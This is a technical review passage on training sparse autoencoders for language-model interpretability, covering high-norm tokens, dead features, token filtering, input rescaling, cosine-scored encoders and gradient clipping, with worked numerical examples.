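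The size of the added loss is more likely to cause confusion. Anthropic scales it to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss, so the sum of the two doubles as soon as one feature counts as dead. A plot of the total loss would show a jump even though the reconstruction had not changed, so the reconstruction loss needs its own plot. The added loss is also as large for one dead feature as for thousands. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ghost gradients did worse than resampling until the team multiplied the added loss by the share of dead features. With 1% of features dead, the added loss is then 1% of the ordinary loss.

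Anthropic's experience shows how much these methods depend on the rest of the training recipe. A bug in its code treated every feature as dead at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the training loss worse. By March 2024, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw a meaningful improvement from ghost gradients, and its April recipe used neither them nor resampling. He et al. also left out an auxiliary loss for dead features, because dead features were rarely a problem in their training.

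## Removing large tokens from the training data

The most direct remedy for high-norm tokens is to train the SAE without them. The language model still reads the complete text, since later tokens attend to earlier ones, but the training program discards some of the resulting activation vectors before they reach the SAE. If K is the set of tokens it keeps, the reconstruction loss is the average over K alone:

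loss = (1/|K|) × Σ ‖x_t − x̂_t‖², summed over the tokens t in K

A discarded token adds nothing to the loss, the gradients or Adam's running averages. The filters in use differ in how they choose K.

### Dropping the first token

The simplest rule drops the first position of every sequence. It needs no measurements, costs little data and is enough for GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B.

A rule that misses some large tokens may achieve little. In Llama-2-7B, the first token has a norm of about 3,040, and ordinary tokens have norms of about 19. The first period or newline has a norm of about 930, assuming the two smaller of the model's four largest values belong to it. In a batch of 4,096 tokens that includes four first tokens and four of these periods or newlines, these eight account for 96% of the initial loss. Removing only the first tokens eliminates most of that loss, but the periods or newlines account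 for 70% of what remains.

In packed sequences with attention blocked between documents, the rule has to drop the first token of each document.

### Dropping special tokens

Special tokens are vocabulary items that mark structure, such as the beginning of a sequence (BOS), the end of a document, padding, or the start of a user's turn. A filter on token identity removes them at every position. It misses large tokens that are not special tokens, including some periods and newlines, and the first word in models without a BOS token, such as Qwen3-4B.

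Filtering by token identity can also remove tokens that aren't large. One example in Decode Research's guide prepares text for GPT-2 by putting a BOS token at the start of every 128-token sequence and an end-of-sequence token between documents. GPT-2 uses the same vocabulary item for both, so a filter that removes BOS tokens by identity would also remove the separators, although only the first token in a sequence has massive activations in GPT-2.

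Removing a few separators does little harm. It could do more harm in a chat model, because the chat template puts markers around every turn and the model may store information about the conversation at those positions. Padding should never reach the SAE, since it is not part of the text.

### Dropping tokens by norm

A norm filter keeps a token only if

‖x‖ ≤ m × (median norm at that layer)

It removes large tokens whatever they are and wherever they appear, including a whole row of repeated dashes at the start of a text. It also adapts to the layer, so it would remove nothing at the output of layer 1 in Llama-2-7B, where the first token is not yet large.

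Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median. All three removed about the same small share of tokens at early and middle layers, so the choice of multiple m hardly matters there. It could matter more in models such as Phi-2 and OPT, where large activations build up over many layers.

Because gradients for a feature's directions grow with the square of a token's norm, the cutoff limits how much a surviving token can do:

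| Cutoff (times the median) | Largest gradient from a kept token, relative to a typical one | Share of initial loss if 0.1% of tokens lie just below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 20 | 400 | 29% |

The middle column assumes zero biases and tokens that point in the same direction. A cutoff of 5 or 10 is safer than 20 unless it removes many more tokens, which is easy to check by counting them.

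The mean norm would be a poor substitute for the median. If one token in 128 has a norm of 3,040 and the rest have norms of 19, the median is 19 but the mean is about 43. A cutoff of 10 times the mean would therefore be more than twice as high as intended.

The filter should run before the program computes any other statistic. In the same example, the average squared norm is about 200 times that of an ordinary token. Suppose a recipe uses the unfiltered data to compute one constant that scales the average squared norm to 1. The squared errors on ordinary tokens are then about 200 times smaller than intended relative to a fixed penalty per active feature, so the SAE will use too few features. Filtering first also makes the mean safer to use for centering.

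A norm filter can't detect a constant offset, and it finds nothing in inputs that the model has just normalized to equal length.

It is hard to tell how common these filters are. The example training runs in Decode Research's guide set none of them, but the guide shows only some of the library's options. For released SAEs, it is often unclear from the available descriptions whether such filters were used.

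### Masking tokens only in evaluation

McDougall and colleagues exclude padding, start and end tokens when they evaluate the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. They measure reconstruction on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and how often features fire on 50,000 such sequences. They don't mention filtering the training data, but they refer to the original Gemma Scope release for details that stayed the same, so it's unclear whether the SAEs were trained on these tokens.

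Masking large tokens during evaluation changes the scores but not the SAE. Suppose a batch has four first tokens with norm 50 and 4,092 other tokens with norm 1. Suppose also that the SAE reconstructs the first tokens perfectly and leaves 20% of the squared norm of the others unexplained. The unexplained share is about 6% over the whole batch and 20% with the first tokens masked. The 20% figure is more useful for studying ordinary text.

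The mask affects feature statistics too. A feature that fires only on the BOS token has a frequency of about 0.1% in sequences of 1,024 tokens, but after masking its frequency is zero and it looks dead. The mask can also hide a feature with enormous activations on the BOS token.

McDougall and colleagues also measure how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. They exclude special tokens from the average, but the reconstruction may still replace the BOS token's activation while the model runs. If it does, a poor reconstruction there can harm predictions at every later token, and the average would include that harm.

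### Running a filtered SAE on a whole text

An SAE trained on filtered data is not trained to reconstruct the removed tokens, so its output on them is essentially arbitrary and can be very large. A simplified example is a JumpReLU SAE with 32,768 features, thresholds of 2, and encoder directions that are random relative to the token, which has 4,096 coordinates. On an ordinary token of norm 19, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so almost none pass the threshold by chance. On a token of norm 3,040, the standard deviation is about 48, and nearly half of all features fire.

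Filtering stops large tokens from affecting training, but the SAE can still produce extreme activations when it runs on complete texts, which include those tokens. Lists of top examples, firing frequencies and average activations therefore need the same filter as the training data.

When researchers insert the SAE into the language model, the excluded tokens should keep their original activations:

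x_new = x if the filter excludes the token, and x̂ otherwise

Replacing them with a bad reconstruction could be disastrous, because some models depend heavily on the first token's large values.

Passing the original activations of large tokens through unchanged leaves part of the model's computation unexplained, including much of what happens at attention sinks, so tracing a prediction back through SAE features will leave gaps there. It also makes the SAE look better when it is judged by the model's loss with reconstructions substituted in, because the model receives exact activations for tokens whose reconstruction errors are especially harmful. This loss is comparable between two SAEs only if the same tokens are passed through in both.

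A norm filter also needs a stored cutoff. A median computed from a prompt of three or four tokens would be unreliable, so the SAE's release should include the median norm from its training data.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

No published study seems to compare SAEs trained with and without high-norm tokens under otherwise equal conditions. Delisle and Tan ran the closest experiment, retraining SAEs after removing the dominant direction from every input. In GPT-2, most of the improvement was on ordinary tokens, which suggests that filtering out high-norm tokens would help ordinary tokens too. But their method keeps every token and supplies the removed part separately, so the gain from filtering may differ in size.

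The benefit should also depend on the sparsity method. With TopK, dropping a large token doesn't free any features for the others. The forum post *BatchTopK* gives an example in which a TopK SAE activates 32 features on the BOS token, even though the text has conveyed almost nothing by then. The BatchTopK SAE leaves most of these for tokens with more content.

Naihin and Stambler describe the opposite problem in BatchTopK: a high norm raises all of a token's scores at once, so the token takes places in the batch regardless of its content. Either problem can occur. A BOS token takes few places if one feature represents it well and the others have negative scores, but many if a large number of features align with it slightly, because they all score highly. Suppose 32 first tokens activate 2,000 features each in a batch of 4,096 tokens with an average budget of 64. They take about a quarter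 of the places, leaving the other tokens about 49 features each, instead of the 64 they would get if the first tokens were filtered out.

It is hard to tell from a released SAE's features whether its training data included first tokens. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists a feature from an SAE for layer 11 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the automatic label "bos". The feature fires on 0.021% of tokens. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 0.1% of tokens are first tokens, so the feature probably fires on at most some of them. Neuronpedia shows no examples of the feature firing, which makes the label even less reliable.

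A useful test would be to train two SAEs on the same number of ordinary tokens, adding large tokens to the training data of only one, and then compare them on ordinary tokens alone. Both SAEs would have the same average number of active features on those ordinary tokens.

### Loss spikes in language-model training

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on skipping tokens. They trained language models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at unusually high learning rates to provoke instability. During sudden spikes from which the loss later recovered, a small group of tokens had losses above 100 and accounted for most of the increase.

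Chen and colleagues compared each token's loss in a 162-million-parameter model with the losses from the preceding 256 steps and skipped extreme outliers. Skipping as little as 0.2% of tokens eliminated the major spikes, but the training loss consistently converged to a higher value. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. They conclude that the causes include the state of the weights or the optimizer as well as the data.

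The tokens were ordinary. In the worst case, the model had to complete "Commandery" after "Command", but it gave an extreme score to a wrong continuation and had a loss of 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma while keeping the same target reduced the loss to 12.7. The researchers found no systematic pattern that a filter could use to remove such cases in advance.

This evidence only weakly supports filtering in SAEs, because language model training differs from SAE training. A token's norm doesn't depend on the state of the SAE, so a fixed rule can find high-norm tokens before training. Dropping them should also do less harm, because they are mostly near-copies of one vector, whereas the language model lost varied examples, many of which it still had to learn.

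The losses also differ. In a language model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output scores is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct token, and its length can't exceed √2, however large the loss. The gradient of an SAE's squared error grows with the error, without limit. A single outlier can therefore disturb an SAE more than a language model, so removing outliers should matter more for SAEs.

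The finding about skipped batches probably carries over to SAEs that are unstable because the learning rate is too high or because resampling has just changed many features. In those cases, removing large tokens may only delay the next spike. Copying the study's loss-based rule would also be risky. An SAE has large relative errors on concepts it hasn't learned yet, so skipping high-loss tokens could prevent it from learning them. A norm filter avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the SAE's errors.

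The sudden spikes occurred mostly in models whose normalization had no learned scale. Adding a learned scale greatly reduced the spikes in five matched pairs of runs. An ordinary SAE has no internal normalization layer, so this remedy doesn't directly apply to it.

Chen and colleagues mainly study a slower failure, in which training looks healthy for a long time and then deteriorates permanently. Adam lets the average output score drift, and when scores are large, rounding to 16 bits erases the small differences between them. In exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Models with 28 million parameters failed earliest when the output layer used the 16-bit format bfloat16 throughout, and later when it kept 32-bit master weights. They stayed stable across five random seeds when the output layer computed in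 32 bits.

SAEs lack this output layer, but rounding could still affect them. Between 2,048 and 4,096, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 16 apart, so rounding can change a feature activation of 3,000 by up to 8, which is large compared with an ordinary token's norm of 19. Decode Research reports that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16 and doesn't know why. Large tokens are one possible reason, and comparing bfloat16 runs with and without a norm filter would be an easy way to test this.

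### Keeping special tokens in chat models

*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), a method for instruction-tuned models that keeps the special tokens but changes how text enters the language model. The usual approach joins unrelated documents and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, 2,048 tokens in this paper, so a token can attend to unrelated text. FAST puts each dialogue in the model's chat template and runs it separately, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens. A shuffled buffer then mixes the activations before they reach the SAE.

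Li and colleagues trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on seven Llama and Qwen models, with about 41 million tokens per SAE. They compared FAST with block training on pretraining text and on the same dialogues. In the error rows below, FAST equals 1:

| Measure | Blocks of pretraining text | Blocks of dialogues | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on special tokens, ReLU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23 | 1.8 | 1 |
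| Squared error on all tokens, ReLU, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Features with a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.0% | 10.2% | 21.1% |

The first row corresponds to the paper's headline figures of 5.1985 for blocks of pretraining text and 0.6468 for FAST. These are base-2 logarithms of the error, and they cover only special tokens, though this isn't stated in the abstract. Much of the gap comes from the data, because ordinary pretraining text contains few or no chat markers, so it is fairer to compare FAST with blocks of dialogues.

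One such comparison used a JumpReLU SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and limited both methods to 2,048 tokens. Block training had about 1.5 times FAST's error on all tokens and 6 times on special tokens. The SAEs used the same penalty weight but may still have had different numbers of active features, and an SAE with more active features can reconstruct better.

For the last row of the table, GPT-4o rated how consistent each feature's five strongest examples were. FAST also did better on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where 23.5% of its features scored 4 or 5, compared with less than 11% for either kind of block training. Five examples is a small sample for judging a feature, especially if a few large tokens can dominate the strongest examples.

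Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to less noisy gradients. They measured the ratio of the average gradient's squared length to the gradient's variance. This ratio is higher when gradients agree. At the first step on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 0.50 with FAST and about 0.25 with block training. The ratio fell when they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each dialogue, which they take as direct evidence that unrelated context causes the noise.

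Large tokens could also explain part of this result. FAST starts a new sequence with every dialogue, and 96.6% of the dialogues have at most 2,048 tokens. With dialogues of 500 tokens, the SAE would receive about four times as many first tokens as with full blocks. First tokens have large, nearly identical gradients, which raises the measured agreement. Adding 512 tokens of other text before the dialogue lowers the agreement, because the dialogue's opening token no longer comes first and first tokens make up a smaller share of the text. Repeating the experiment with a norm filter would distinguish between the two explanations.

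Li and colleagues also tested whether features for special tokens, such as the one that opens a turn, affect the model's answers. They strengthened individual features on 1,010 instructions. Increases of 15 to 50 made the answers more relevant and engaging, while increases above 100 led to repetition. Li and colleagues suggest that these features encode essential reasoning abilities, but the results don't support a claim that strong, because a large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will eventually disrupt it.

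The result is still a reason not to drop every special token from a chat model's data, because an SAE trained that way would be unlikely to learn these features. A norm filter is better because it removes the marker that opens the dialogue if its activation is very large, but keeps the same marker in later turns where its norm is ordinary.

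## Rescaling the inputs and the encoder's score

Rescaling keeps every token in the training data but changes the length of each token's vector before passing it to the SAE. SAE papers call two such operations "normalization", but only one of them addresses tokens with unusually long vectors.

### One constant for all tokens, or one for each

Dataset-level scaling divides every input by the same number s:

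x′ = x / s

McDougall and colleagues choose s so that the average squared norm is 1, and Anthropic chooses it so that the average norm is the square root of the number of coordinates. Per-token scaling, which Gao and colleagues use, divides each token by its own length, after subtracting the average m of that token's coordinates from each of them:

x′ = (x − m**1**) / ‖x − m**1**‖

where **1** is a vector of ones. Suppose one token in 1,000 has norm 1,000 and nearly all the others have norms close to 20. With 4,096 coordinates and m = 0, three tokens come out like this:

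| Token | Original norm | Average squared norm set to 1 | Average norm set to 64 | Per-token scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 0.53 | 61 | 1 |
| Somewhat long | 30 | 0.80 | 92 | 1 |
| Very long | 1,000 | 26.7 | 3,050 | 1 |

Under either form of dataset-level scaling, the very long token still has 50 times the norm of the ordinary one. Rare large tokens distort the scaling constant s more when it is computed from squared norms. An ordinary token then ends up at about half the intended norm, compared with 95% when s is computed from plain norms.

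### What dataset-level scaling is for

Typical activation norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. Squared errors grow with the norm, but a penalty of λ per active feature doesn't, so the same λ would produce a much denser SAE on a layer with large activations. McDougall and colleagues divide each layer's activations by a constant specific to that layer, which lets them reuse their settings across layers and sublayers. Anthropic gives the same reason for rescaling when comparing models of different sizes.

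The constant matters even more when one SAE reconstructs several layers at once, because the loss sums the errors from all the layers. Without separate scaling, the layer with the longest activation vectors would dominate the loss. McDougall and colleagues therefore scale each layer separately in their multi-layer models.

After training, they rescale the SAE's weights so that it accepts raw activations. One way to do this in a JumpReLU SAE is to multiply the biases and thresholds by s and leave the encoder and decoder directions alone. Each score is then

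w_i · x + s b_i = s (w_i · x′ + b_i)

so the same features fire, but s times as strongly. With s = 37.4, as in the second numerical column of the table, a feature activation of 2 during training becomes 75 in the released SAE. A large number in a released SAE may therefore reflect nothing more than a change of units.

The correction can also be applied to the penalty, since multiplying the penalty by s² has the same effect on its balance with the squared error as dividing the squared error by s². The normalized SAE does this by multiplying its L1 penalty by the square of the layer's mean norm. It also passes each feature's score through ReLU and then tanh, so no activation can exceed 1, and lets the decoder directions have any length. Random noise added to the scores during training discourages tiny activations paired with very long decoder directions.

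In small tests on GPT-2, the number of active features no longer rose with a layer's mean norm, and the norms of the reconstructions were closer to those of the inputs than with an ordinary L1 penalty. But squared error was slightly higher, and training took longer to converge. The tests compared layers, not tokens, and the design seems poorly suited to data where a few tokens have very large norms. Because activations stay below 1, a single feature that reconstructs a token of norm 1,000 needs a decoder vector with at least that norm, so the extreme value moves from the activation into the weights. Some of the learned features had almost the same direction, perhaps because the SAE needed vectors of several lengths in that direction.

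### What per-token scaling discards

Per-token scaling makes the loss depend on relative error. With m = 0,

‖x/‖x‖ − x̂′‖² = ‖x − ‖x‖x̂′‖² / ‖x‖²

With per-token scaling, an error of 10% of a token's norm adds 0.01 to the loss whether that norm is 20 or 1,000. Dividing only the loss by ‖x‖² would also balance the errors, but the encoder would still receive inputs with very different norms. When the inputs themselves are scaled, a feature's score is the norm of its encoder vector times a cosine, plus a bias, so it can never exceed ‖w_i‖ + b_i, however large the token's original norm.

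Normalizing the inputs removes each token's norm and average coordinate. Two tokens whose input vectors point in the same direction therefore get identical feature activations, even if one vector is 50 times as long as the other. Like LayerNorm, this normalization does not remove an offset shared by all tokens.

Per-token scaling stops first tokens from dominating the loss, but it also preserves their unusual direction. In SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, Gao and colleagues always found a feature for the first position among the three that fired most often. It was active on about 30% of tokens, but its most common value, between 14.6 and 14.8, occurred only on first tokens. Its smaller values on other tokens looked uninterpretable, and they think these are interference from directions that overlap with the first token's. There also seemed to be a second feature pointing in nearly the opposite direction,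 which they suspect is a symptom of failed optimization.

It also doesn't rule out numerical problems. In Gao and colleagues' largest runs, the auxiliary loss for dead features occasionally became NaN, the value computers use for an undefined result. When this happened, they set the loss to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

### Restoring the norm

The language model needs activations at their original scale, so anyone who inserts the reconstruction into the model has to put back the two missing numbers:

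x̂ = ‖x − m**1**‖ x̂′ + m**1**

Both come from the original activation, so the SAE's features don't explain them. Restoring them also brings back large values. A feature that contributes 0.8 to a scaled token contributes 16 to a token of norm 20 and 800 to a token of norm 1,000. Errors grow in the same way. If the reconstruction error is 10% of the long token's norm, the restored error has a norm of 100, five times that of an ordinary token. This may help explain why reconstructed first tokens hurt GPT-2's predictions so much in Gao and colleagues' tests.

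An experiment that steers the model by adding to a feature should also state which scale it uses, because raising the feature by 0.5 on every scaled token changes the long token 50 times as much as the ordinary one.

### Training after a normalization layer

A transformer rescales each token's activation vector before every attention and feed-forward block, so a researcher can record activations after that step instead of computing the norms separately. Gao and colleagues recorded most of theirs directly after a LayerNorm because the next block uses the residual stream in that form. They moved the LayerNorm's learned scale into the attention weights, which left every vector with the same length.

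If the learned scale is kept, token vectors can again differ in length, but a coordinate that the next block hardly uses may shrink to almost zero. McDougall and colleagues train their transcoders on inputs scaled this way. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input.

Their SAEs for feed-forward outputs also read activations after an RMSNorm, but Owen and colleagues blame this output normalization for Gemma 3's huge values. Measuring the activation norms is safer than assuming that a normalization layer has made them small.

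An SAE trained at such a point describes the input to one block. Other blocks apply their own learned scales to the residual stream, so a coordinate that is negligible for one block may matter for another.

### Dead features in a birdsong model

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a developer training TopK SAEs on the activations of Bird-MAE, a transformer trained on bird recordings. About 80% of the SAE features were dead from the start.

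To find the cause, the developer recorded 300,000 activation vectors from layer 14 of Bird-MAE, each with 1,024 coordinates, and another 300,000 from the vision model DINOv3 for comparison. A histogram of all 307 million Bird-MAE values showed two clusters. The left cluster looked much like DINOv3's distribution, but wider. The right cluster came entirely from coordinate 296, whose values ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625.

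The developer then followed that coordinate through the network for one recording. Its value was normal when it entered the first block and about 2,200 when it left, while the other coordinates mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The attention output looked ordinary. The jump came from the first feed-forward block, where the weights that write to coordinate 296 were abnormally large, and no later block corrected the value.

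The fix was to record activations after the LayerNorm that precedes each feed-forward block. OSU NLP Group reports that training then worked normally, but does not give the new share of dead features. It attributes the improvement to a learned scale near zero for coordinate 296.

That explanation is plausible because dividing by each token's length would not have been enough. Suppose coordinate 296 is 3,000 and the others have a typical size of 3. LayerNorm without its learned scale turns these into about 32 and 0.03, so coordinate 296 is still about 1,000 times larger than the others on every token. A learned scale of 0.01 for that coordinate would reduce the 32 to 0.3. The learned scale also explains why LayerNorm could help here but work poorly as preprocessing for the protein model ESM3, where Simon and colleagues rescaled tokens without scales learned by the model.

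Subtracting the mean would have removed the constant part of coordinate 296 but not its variation, which spans about 2,000 and could still dominate the loss. Recording the activations after the LayerNorm deals with both. The developer did not compare the two remedies.

Histograms are a quick first check, but an offset spread over hundreds of coordinates would not show up in them as a separate cluster. The reference model also needs checking. DINOv3 looked fine at this size and layer, but one layer of the larger DINOv3-7B was among Simon and colleagues' worst cases.

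### How long tokens take places from others

Differences in norm also affect which features a BatchTopK SAE keeps. To see how long tokens take places from others, as Naihin and Stambler describe, take a batch of three tokens with an average budget of two features each, so that BatchTopK keeps the six largest scores. Each token has cosines of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 with four features whose encoder directions have length 1, and its other scores are negative:

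| Token | Scores | Features kept | Features kept after per-token scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, norm 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, norm 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| C, norm 50 | 30, 20, 15, 5 | 4 | 2 |

Token C keeps a feature with a cosine of only 0.1, while A and B each lose one with a cosine of 0.4. The effect doesn't require a massive activation, because if C had norm 1.5, its third score would be 0.45 and it would still take three of the six places. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the competition, so C no longer takes places directly from A and B. But with a threshold of 0.5, C at its original norm would still activate all four of its features, while A and B would activate one each.

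BatchTopK is working correctly here, because the loss gives more weight to tokens with longer input vectors. If the decoder directions are orthogonal and have length 1, keeping C's weakest feature lowers the total squared error by 25, while keeping a feature with a score of 0.4 on A lowers it by only 0.16. Per-token scaling changes both the loss and the selection.

With per-token TopK, long tokens can't take places from others, because every token has its own k places.

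### A score based mostly on direction

Naihin and Stambler leave the inputs and the loss alone and change only the encoder's score. In their cosine-scored SAE, it is

s_i(x) = e^b × ‖x_c‖^a × cos(x_c, w_i) + b_i

where x_c is the input minus the decoder bias, and training sets a and b. With a = 1, this is the usual dot product with an encoder direction of fixed length, multiplied by a constant. With a = 0, the score depends only on direction. One version shares a single a among all features, and another gives each feature its own.

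With a at zero and no extra scale, the SAE hardly learned anything because its reconstructions were too small. In a short run on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, it explained 0.9% of the variance and 97% of its features died. Activations can't be much larger than 1, the decoder directions have length 1, and about 80 features are active per token, so the norm of a reconstruction can hardly exceed 80, while a typical input has a norm of about 407. A learned constant e^b raised the explained variance to 45%, but 76% of features still died.

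Another version, called magnitude-bypass, also keeps activations between 0 and 1 but rescales the finished reconstruction to the input's true length, much like the restoration step for per-token scaling. Naihin and Stambler compared the designs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 500 million training tokens and 65,536 features:

| Encoder | Variance explained | Dead features | Accuracy of the best single feature | Variance explained, longest quarter of tokens |
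|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.770 | 0% | 0.667 | −184 |
| Cosine, shared a | 0.769 | 0% | 0.808 | 0.33 |
| Cosine, separate a | 0.771 | 0% | 0.813 | 0.25 |
| Magnitude-bypass | 0.767 | 4.3% | 0.783 | −0.20 |

Each figure in the accuracy column is the mean over eight tests, such as identifying a programming language or a news topic. The figures in the first three rows are also averaged over three training runs.

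The gains were uneven. When each feature had its own *a*, accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 at identifying languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 at identifying programming languages. Excluding those two tests, the average gain was still about 9 points. Accuracy at detecting sentiment fell from 0.915 to 0.880, perhaps because the norm contains some information about sentiment. Individual features were no easier to interpret. A language model could describe and then predict 19% to 21% of them with any of the encoders.

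The last column shows that the cosine versions still do poorly on the longest tokens. They explain 25% to 33% of the variance there, compared with 73% to 78% in each of the other quarters. Activations that barely grow with a token's length can't easily reconstruct a very long token.

### Does the model ignore the norm?

The argument for cosine scoring is that each block normalizes its input, so the input's norm doesn't directly affect the block's output. To test this, Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the norms of random pairs of activations. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms. The norm still has an indirect effect because later blocks add their outputs to the unnormalized vector, and adding the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

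They also argue that training could have returned to the dot product but never did. The shared a settled at 0.258 at layer 18, so a token 50 times as long gets scores only about 2.7 times as large. No feature's own a exceeded 0.5. But every run started at a = 0, so training moved away from pure cosine. At layer 27, the features' average a was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. The exponent may not have finished rising. Runs that start at a = 1 would test the argument much better.

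### How far to trust the gain

Shorter runs make the size of the improvement uncertain. Naihin and Stambler report three comparisons with BatchTopK that have the same stated layer, dictionary size, sparsity and budget of 50 million tokens:

| Comparison | Standard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Between sparsity methods | 0.530 | 0.648 |
| Between numbers of active features | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| Between scores applied after training | 0.694 | 0.766 |

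The cosine encoder is more accurate in all three comparisons, by 7 to 12 points. But the standard SAE's accuracy varies by 20 points across them, which is more than the 14.6-point gain in the main result, and in two of the three it is higher than after ten times as much training. The cosine encoder's advantage therefore looks reliable, but its size looks uncertain.

Cosine scoring also helped with per-token TopK, where tokens don't compete for places, raising accuracy from 0.731 to 0.802. Preventing some tokens from taking places from others therefore explains only part of the gain. In the per-token comparison, 91.7% of features were dead with the standard encoder, 80.5% when the length of its encoder directions was fixed, and 6.1% with cosine scoring.

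It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better features. Only 8,661 features in the standard dictionary had a match in the cosine dictionary, and Naihin and Stambler attribute about 87% of the gain to features that the standard SAE never learned. But when they applied a cosine score to a trained standard SAE without changing its weights, accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the level of an SAE trained with that score. Applying the dot product to the cosine SAE lowered its accuracy to 0.698. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from removing the norm when the features are read, since a probe works better if a token with a large norm doesn't inflate every activation. Switching scores after training still doesn't replace retraining, because it reduced the standard SAE's explained variance from 0.709 to 0.599.

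Tokens with very large activation norms could account for much of the rest. The standard SAE's unmatched features fire on activations with an average norm of 9,689, or 48 times the average token's. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes the factor of 48 as a ratio of feature activations. If it refers to norms, a filter at ten times the median norm might remove many of the tokens responsible. Naihin and Stambler don't report a standard SAE trained without such tokens, so the gain over a simple norm filter is unknown.

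The gain was 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, but it disappeared at deep layers of Pythia and Falcon models, which use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. Naihin and Stambler could not test JumpReLU fairly, because thousands of features stayed active per token in their short runs. When they randomly varied the inputs' norms during training, explained variance fell by 4.5% to 5.8% for the cosine SAE and by 1.8% to 3.4% for the standard SAE.

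The overall scale of the data still matters with cosine scoring. Naihin and Stambler start e^b at the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 64 for Mistral-7B. At layer 8, the typical norm is only 6.3, and every feature died. Starting e^b at the average norm fixed this. Scaling the whole dataset to an average norm of 64 before training, as in Anthropic's recipe, should also avoid the mismatch.

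## Gradient clipping and robust loss functions

Gradient clipping and robust loss functions limit how far a token with large activations can move the weights. Clipping shrinks large gradients after they are computed, while a robust loss gives large errors less weight in the loss itself. Unlike rescaling, neither method changes what the encoder receives or how it scores a token.

### Clipping the whole gradient

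Clipping by global norm treats the gradients of all the weights as one long vector g. If its length exceeds a limit c, the program replaces it with

g* = g × c / ‖g‖

and otherwise leaves it alone. Since g is already an average over the batch, clipping multiplies every token's contribution by the same number. It shortens the gradient without turning it.

Suppose the ordinary tokens in a batch produce a gradient of length 0.5, and one large token adds a gradient of length 20 in an unrelated direction. Clipping to a limit of 1 divides both by about 20, which leaves the large token's part with length 1 and the ordinary part with length 0.025. The ratio is still 40 to 1, so the large token determines the direction, and the ordinary part is a twentieth of its usual size.

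Whether clipping helps with Adam depends on how often large gradients occur. In the earlier example with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999, a gradient of 100 after a long run of ones caused a step about 30 times the usual size, then slowed later steps enough to lose about 1,500 ordinary steps' worth of movement. If the norm of the whole gradient grows a hundredfold in that step and the clipping limit is twice the usual norm, clipping reduces the 100 to 2. The step is then only about twice the usual size, and the slowdown afterwards loses about 1.5 steps' worth of movement. Weights that the large token doesn't affect lose almost all of one step's movement, because clipping reduces their gradient from 1 to 0.02.

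Clipping has much less effect when every batch contains large tokens. If it divides every gradient by 50, it also divides the root of Adam's average squared gradient by 50, so the steps stay the same. Clipping still matters for batches that happen to contain no large token. With batches of 4,096 tokens from sequences of 1,024, about 2% of batches contain no first token. Without clipping, ordinary tokens produce tiny steps in these batches because Adam's average is still high. If clipping has kept the gradients from other batches small, the steps can be close to full size. A batch of 32,768 tokens contains 32 first tokens on average and practically never lacks one.

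### What a limit of 1 means for an SAE

SAE recipes that clip gradients often set the limit to 1. Anthropic did so in January 2025, and Stevens recommends the same value and reports no problems with it. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used this limit for TopK SAEs on Pythia, Qwen and Llama models. None of them reports a comparison with unclipped training, and no published SAE study seems to contain one.

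The effect of a limit of 1 depends on the units. Take a token of norm a, and suppose the SAE leaves 20% of its squared norm unexplained. If the active features have decoder directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, the gradient for the whole decoder has length

2‖r‖ × √(Σ f_i²) ≈ 0.8 a²

When the gradients of B such tokens point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.8 a²/√B. One token 50 times as long contributes 2,500 × 0.8 a²/B. This gives very different figures for three plausible setups:

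| Typical norm | Squared error | Batch size | Usual gradient length | Length with one token 50 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Sum over coordinates | 32,768 | 18 | 250 |
| 64 | Average over 4,096 coordinates | 32,768 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Sum over coordinates | 4,096 | 0.013 | 0.49 |

The first row uses Anthropic's batch size and its input scale for a model with 4,096 coordinates. A clipping limit of 1 would shorten nearly every gradient in that row, so a step with a long token would have the same overall gradient length as any other step. The second row differs only in averaging the squared error over coordinates, as some training code does. The third row uses the input scale and batch size of Gemma Scope 2. In the last two rows, the long token makes the gradient about 14 and 39 times longer than usual, but a limit of 1 would not shorten it.

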